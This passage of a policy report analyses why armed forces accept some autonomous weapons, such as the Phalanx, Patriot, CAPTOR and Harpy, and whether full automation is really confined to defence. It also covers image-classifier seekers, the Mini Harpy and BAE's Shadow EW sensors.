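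The newest kind of weapon here identifies vehicles by their appearance. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, a March 2026 interview with Schneider, Horowitz described a loitering munition that flies to an area, switches on its seeker and checks each image in turn for a Russian tank. If it finds one, it attacks, and nobody can recall it. Russia may already have something similar. Tan reports that in February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a drone that can reportedly use AI to select and attack targets without an operator.

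| Weapon | Defensive purpose | Materiel target | Distinctive signature | Bounded area | Bounded time | Someone can stop it | Too little time for a human decision | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-defence gun (Phalanx) | Yes | Yes | Mostly: incoming objects that meet preset criteria | Yes, close to the ship | As long as the crew leaves automatic mode on | Yes, though perhaps after a wrong shot | Yes | Scharre and Horowitz; Horowitz |
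| Area air defence in automatic mode (Patriot) | Yes | Yes, including crewed aircraft | Partly: it has misidentified friendly aircraft | Fixed site, long reach | As long as the crew leaves automatic mode on | Yes, with the same delay | Yes for missiles, probably not always for aircraft | Scharre and Horowitz; Defense Science Board |
| Torpedo mine (CAPTOR) | Mixed | Yes, crewed submarines | Yes, stored sounds | Yes, anchored, plus the torpedo's run | Unknown | No | No, it waits | Military Periscope; VP-4 Association; Janes; Scharre and Horowitz |
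| Anti-radiation missile (HARM) | Usually not | Yes | Yes, radar signal | Yes, narrow | About four and a half minutes | No | No, the pilot selects the radar | Scharre and Horowitz; Schneider |
| Harpy | No | Yes | Yes, stored radar signals | The crew sets it, but it can be wide | Hours, up to nine | No | No, it waits | Scharre and Horowitz; CEPA |
| Mini Harpy, autonomous mode | No | Yes for radars; unclear for targets "of all types" | Yes for radars; unknown for camera images | Range of 100 km; search area unknown | About an hour | Accounts differ | No | IAI; The Aviationist; Watts and Bode |
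| Drone that selects vehicles by image | No | Yes, usually crewed | Weaker, a learned appearance | Unknown | Unknown | No | No | Schneider; Tan |

"Materiel" does not mean unoccupied, since a torpedo that sinks a submarine kills its crew.

The HARM is included only for comparison, because its pilot selects the radar. There is too little evidence about the use of the last two weapons in the table to call them accepted. That leaves the gun, area air defence, the torpedo mine and the Harpy. The gun and area air defence both have a defensive purpose, a person who can stop them and, at least against missiles, too little time for human approval. The Harpy has none of these features, and the mine has at best a partly defensive purpose. Because the three features occur together, we can't tell from these weapons which one armed forces care about.

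All four weapons attack equipment and identify it by features their makers could specify in advance, though Patriot does so less reliably. This suggests that acceptance depends on the type of target and its signature. But four weapons are a very small sample, and a feature they share may not be the reason armed forces accepted them.

### Speed does not explain the Harpy

The most persuasive argument for automatic fire is that a person could not react in time. That argument doesn't apply to the Harpy, which can circle for hours, or to a mine waiting on the seabed.

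A Harpy succeeds only against a radar that keeps transmitting during the attack, and a person with a data link could use that time to call off the dive. This weakens the possible objection that a request for approval would arrive too late because radars sometimes transmit for only a few seconds. IAI sells a smaller, faster drone, the Mini Harpy, with an "abort and re-attack" capability. If the radar does go silent while someone is deciding, the attacker loses a chance to hit it but can wait for another, whereas a ship's crew that waits too long may lose the ship.

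The Harpy's crew cannot intervene during the attack because it has no link to the drone, not because events move too fast. Some newer weapons can attack without a human for a related reason. Horowitz told Schneider that Russian jamming kept cutting Ukrainian pilots off from their attack drones, and that some Ukrainian weapons can now finish an attack alone if the link fails in the last kilometre.

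Accepting that argument would make it much harder to confine automatic fire to defence. Incoming missiles leave only the defender short of time, but jamming affects both sides, and probably the attacker more, because its drones fly towards the enemy's transmitters. The Harpy is a precedent for automatic fire in attack, since armed forces accepted it without any argument from speed. The precedent is limited, because the pilot of an ordinary Ukrainian drone has usually chosen the target before the link fails.

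### Is the Harpy only a rare exception?

Scharre and Horowitz call the Harpy and the Russian-made torpedo mine "isolated exceptions", but count at least 30 countries with supervised defences. Horowitz now estimates that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Problem Defining Autonomous Weapons*, diplomats at the early UN talks usually mentioned only two or three autonomous weapons in service, such as the Harpy and an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells. Tan found no reports that the United States has deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon.

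These counts are the main evidence that an institutional limit exists. A taboo can persist despite a few violations, and one Israeli company's product does not show that other armed forces feel free to automate attack.

A count of these weapons doesn't show why armed forces have so few of them. Radar-hunting drones could be rare because few countries need them, or because several projects failed for ordinary reasons of cost and engineering. The count also depends on which weapons are considered to choose their own targets. Scharre and Horowitz start from the view that autonomous weapons generally do not exist yet, and argue that a definition covering "wide swathes of existing weapons is almost certainly wrong". Given that starting point, automatic attack was bound to look unusual. If every missile that locks on to a target after launch counted as choosing it, automatic attack would look common.

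The distinction between the HARM and the Harpy is still sensible, since a HARM pilot has a particular radar in mind and a Harpy crew does not. Scharre's later definition is less helpful for counting autonomous weapons. His book *Army of None*, which Brookings quotes, describes loitering munitions as fully autonomous weapons that no human can stop. That fits the Harpy, but most loitering munitions now on the market have an operator.

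Weapons that could attack alone but don't are better evidence of a real limit. One example besides LOCAAS, which has a data link, is the Altius, an offensive drone made by the American company Anduril. Tan writes that it can recognise and track targets and carry out a whole mission by itself, yet an operator reportedly has to approve each attack. But Tan also says that such policies often reflect technical weaknesses. If that is the case here, the approval requirement could be dropped once the weaknesses are fixed.

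Horowitz's discussion of autonomous weapons gives little support to the idea that full automation is limited to defence. He oversaw the office that rewrote the Pentagon's policy, and he judges which missions suit these weapons by their targets and surroundings. Ships and aircraft are easier targets than individual people, and an autonomous tank would be one of the hardest weapons to build and test. He considers a future uncrewed aircraft that launches missiles at enemy bombers by itself, and a missile with a machine-learned seeker that nobody can overrule after launch. He objects to neither on the grounds that it attacks. If the Pentagon had a settled objection to automating attack, he would probably have mentioned it.

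Horowitz does report something close to a limit, though. Many people inside the Pentagon wrongly believed that its policy prohibited autonomous weapons, and he thinks this belief has held such weapons back. A mistaken belief in a ban can restrain an institution much as a real ban would. But this belief covered all autonomous weapons, not only offensive ones, and it would weaken once a senior official corrected it, as Horowitz was trying to do.

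### Defence may bring the real conditions with it

According to the shorthand explanation, armed forces can accept a warship's automatic gun without valuing defence for its own sake, because the conditions of defending a ship make automatic fire safer. An object flying at a warship at high speed is almost always a weapon. The gun stays on the ship, its range is short, and its crew is close enough to switch it off.

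Scharre and Horowitz list factors that make an autonomous weapon more or less risky, including whether it stays in one place, how wide an area it can patrol, how cluttered its surroundings are, how destructive it is, and whether it targets objects or people. The list does not include whether the weapon is used for attack or defence. They also note that there are fewer civilians under the sea, which helps explain why navies tolerated torpedo mines with no supervisor. Horowitz's rule of thumb is that autonomous weapons are easier to envisage the "cleaner" the battlefield is.

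Sources with quite different interests give similar reasons for accepting or limiting automation, and none relies on the difference between attack and defence. Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty, says so many loitering munitions have an operator who must approve each strike because it is uncertain when and where they will strike, and there are many civilians and civilian objects on the ground. IAI, which sells the weapons, advertises the Mini Harpy's "Man in the Loop" as a way "to avoid collateral damage". Mind Matters (2023), a technology opinion site, uses the Harpy as its example of a weapon that is easier to vet because it has a single narrow job.

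Patriot is the most serious problem for this explanation. It covers a wide area in automatic mode, and armed forces kept it even after it caused friendly-fire deaths in 2003. Someone who thinks full automation really is limited to defence could argue that armed forces tolerated those deaths because Patriot is defensive, and would have scrapped an attacking weapon with the same record.

The Defense Science Board's later recommendations suggest otherwise. The board thought Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but not a war with few enemy missiles and thousands of friendly flights, so it recommended more operator involvement. Patriot was just as defensive as before, but the board wanted less automation because the conditions had changed. This is some of the best evidence for the shorthand explanation, although a committee's advice doesn't show how far the army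 followed it.

The Harpy poses a different problem. It can fly for hours and nobody can stop it, so it fails two conditions that seem important. If the explanation is right, armed forces must let one condition make up for another. They would accept a long flight if the target's signature is clear, as with the Harpy, and a less certain signature if the flight is short. Britain's Brimstone missile fits the second case, since it picks out armoured vehicles by itself but does not loiter. LOCAAS fits less well, because the US Air Force still wanted an operator even though the weapon searched a limited area for vehicles by their shape.

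A rule fitted to so few weapons could easily be a coincidence, so it is more useful as a prediction. If it is right, officials should find a drone that hunts vehicles by image for several hours harder to approve than either a Harpy or a similar image-guided drone that flies for five minutes, even though all three are offensive. The V2U may be early evidence against the prediction, but this report has no figures for its flight time or search area, and the claim that it is autonomous comes from Ukrainian intelligence. Russia was also fighting a war under heavy jamming, where an army may accept risks that it would reject in a peacetime purchase.

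### When calling a weapon defensive pays

Brookings describes how loitering munitions would clear an area of air defences so that fighter jets could follow without needing to be stealthy from the start. An official could accurately describe this as either protecting aircrew or opening the way for a bombing raid.

US policy leaves some room for the first description, because its 2023 exemptions cover weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles as well as those that defend crewed ships and bases. If the convenient-label explanation is right, officials would keep stretching such exemptions to fit the weapons they wanted.

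But the makers and buyers of these weapons often don't call them defensive. The US Navy's replacement for CAPTOR belongs to an "offensive" mining programme, and IAI sells the Harpy to forces that are planning strikes. If "defensive" were the usual disguise for automatic attack, one would expect these weapons to be the first to get that label.

Calling a weapon defensive is useful only where a rule treats defensive weapons more leniently. The Pentagon's directive does not cover mines, so the navy gains nothing under it by calling a mine defensive. IAI's foreign customers don't have to follow the directive either. A programme is most likely to use the label for convenience in borderline cases under the American exemptions, where it can avoid two rounds of senior review.

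Horowitz writes that those exemptions are justified because weapons that protect bases and ships have existed for decades and the ordinary reviews are enough to keep them safe. This reason rests on experience with particular weapons, so it would not cover a new radar-hunting drone that escorts reconnaissance drones into enemy airspace, even if the wording of the exemption did. If the Pentagon exempted such a drone, that would be a recognisable misuse, with "defensive" serving only as a label. There is no public example so far, so the possibility is more useful as a warning about the policy's wording than as an explanation of why armed forces bought the weapons in the table.

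### Does the precedent cover learned classifiers?

The precedent matters more if it extends to weapons that recognise many kinds of target by their appearance. As with the Harpy, a trained person launches Horowitz's tank-hunting drone into an area, it looks for one kind of military equipment, and no one can call it back. Someone could argue that if the Harpy is acceptable, so is the new drone, because it merely has a better sensor.

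The argument has some force. A camera can detect things that a radar receiver can't, so a well-trained classifier might recognise a school underneath a radar and abort the attack. Horowitz would judge such weapons by whether they do at least as well as existing ones, and tired soldiers and simple radar seekers don't set a very high standard. The model's rules also don't have to change in flight. Engineers can train a classifier beforehand and then freeze it, which makes it as fixed as a Harpy's library, and CEPA found no evidence of weapons on the battlefield that learn during use.

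A fixed classifier is still harder to check. Suppose testers want to know whether a seeker confuses any of 5 target types with any of 20 civilian ones. That gives 100 pairs. For vehicles, they might also want to vary the viewing angle in 12 steps, the light in 4 and the amount of camouflage in 3:

5 × 20 × 12 × 4 × 3 = 14,400 cases

Adding five kinds of weather would raise the total to 72,000. These numbers are invented, and the radio seeker's list would be longer than 100 in practice because radar signals vary too. But each new condition multiplies the number of cases, which supports the claim in Mind Matters that contingencies may grow exponentially with complexity. Testers can sample the cases instead of trying them all, but they have to trust that the classifier works in the untested ones, and its mistakes may not resemble human ones.

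Adding target types can also extend "materiel target" to objects that civilians use. An air-defence radar is military equipment wherever it stands, but a pickup truck may belong to a farmer or a rocket crew. A weapon could recognise every pickup correctly and still attack civilians. The Harpy is therefore a reasonable precedent for weapons that use learned classifiers to attack a few unmistakably military objects in sparsely populated places, but a poor one for weapons with a long list of targets that civilians also use.

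Some weapons may already go beyond what the precedent supports. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists Russia's Lancet, a loitering munition, among weapons that reportedly have AI-based autonomous targeting. That function does not prove that anyone has used the Lancet without an operator, and the same is true of the Kargu-2 in Libya.

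### The Mini Harpy

When the Mini Harpy homes on radars, most of its table entries match or improve on the Harpy's. IAI lists its endurance as one hour, so even at its listed speed of 200 knots (370 kilometres an hour), it would cover much less distance than a Harpy NG does in nine hours. If the operator can stop an attack in autonomous mode, the Mini Harpy also has the supervision that the Harpy lacks.

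Two entries get worse if the Mini Harpy selects targets with its cameras. The target would no longer have to be a radar, and the signature would be unknown, because IAI doesn't explain whether the drone compares images with stored shapes or uses a learned classifier. A buyer that approved the Mini Harpy because it already had the Harpy would be relying on a similarity that applies to the radar-homing seeker but not to the cameras.

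### Cheap radio sensors

The other case, Shadow EW, is a family of small electronic-warfare devices without cameras, launched by the arms maker BAE Systems on 15 September 2026. Aviation Week's *BAE Launches EW Family For Low-Cost Munitions, Drones* (2026) describes them as passive radio sensors that could spread "sensing and targeting capabilities to thousands of munitions and drones". They are not weapons, and at least two of the three models can transmit as well as receive. *BAE Launches Shadow EW Product Family* (Petersen, 2026) includes deception and situational awareness among the intended uses. *Shadow EW* (Σταύρου, 2026), a Greek report on the launch, adds targeting, and the company's page *Small Form Factor Electronic Warfare Solutions* mentions guidance. None of these accounts describes a munition that chooses its own target.

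The hardware would suit one, however. BAE Systems' *Shadow EW 500* describes a model that weighs about three kilograms and can work out the direction and location of a transmitter. It is for drones and for what the company calls "affordable mass", meaning weapons cheap enough to use in large numbers. Production should start in 2029. According to BAE Systems' *Shadow EW 100*, a second model of about the same weight should enter production in 2027.

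If a manufacturer built a Harpy-like munition around such a sensor, the signature entry could stay at "yes" as long as the software compared signals with a short list of military radars. But the Shadow EW 500 covers frequencies from 10 megahertz to 18 gigahertz, a range that includes mobile phones and soldiers' handheld radios as well as many radars. A munition that homed on phones or handheld radios would technically attack equipment, but it would in effect attack the people holding it, so the materiel entry would have to change to "no".

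A Harpy able to locate a transmitter could store the radar's position and continue to that spot if the radar went silent, even if the radar truck had driven off. It could also send the position to an operator for approval before attacking.

The table omits the number of weapons, which matters because cheap sensors make it affordable to use many more of them. At the invented rate from the earlier example, 2 false matches in 50 sorties, 1,000 sorties by cheap munitions would produce an average of 40 false matches, even if every other entry in the table were the same. An armed force's acceptance of a few dozen expensive drones therefore does not mean it has accepted thousands of cheap ones.

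### What would separate the explanations

The clearest evidence that full automation is really limited to defence would be an armed force refusing a safe offensive weapon. An example of such a weapon would be a radar-hunting drone that flies for 20 minutes over open sea, attacks one type of military radar, and has a reliable link through which an operator can stop it. This drone would meet more of the conditions in the table than Patriot does. If officials rejected it and recorded that they would not automate an attack, that would be strong evidence against the shorthand explanation. We would learn nothing about either explanation if they rejected it because it cost too much.

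If officials approved an offensive automatic weapon, that would be evidence against a real limit to defence, particularly if they also rejected a defensive weapon that was harder to control. The two decisions together would be much more informative than either alone.

The opposite decisions would be evidence that the limit is real. If officials rejected the drone over open sea and then approved an unsupervised missile battery that could fire at any unidentified aircraft over a busy air route, they would clearly be giving weight to defence itself. One would also have to check whether they had called the battery defensive before they needed the approval, in case they chose the label to get it.

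Landmines already provide some evidence of this kind. Most states banned anti-personnel mines even though armies used them largely for defence, which fits the shorthand explanation. But in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving the ban, citing the threat from Russia. The mines were as indiscriminate as before, but those governments had a greater need for defence, and they put it ahead of conditions that the shorthand explanation treats as decisive. Still, choosing a weapon that helps against invasion doesn't show that they would refuse an automatic weapon for attack.
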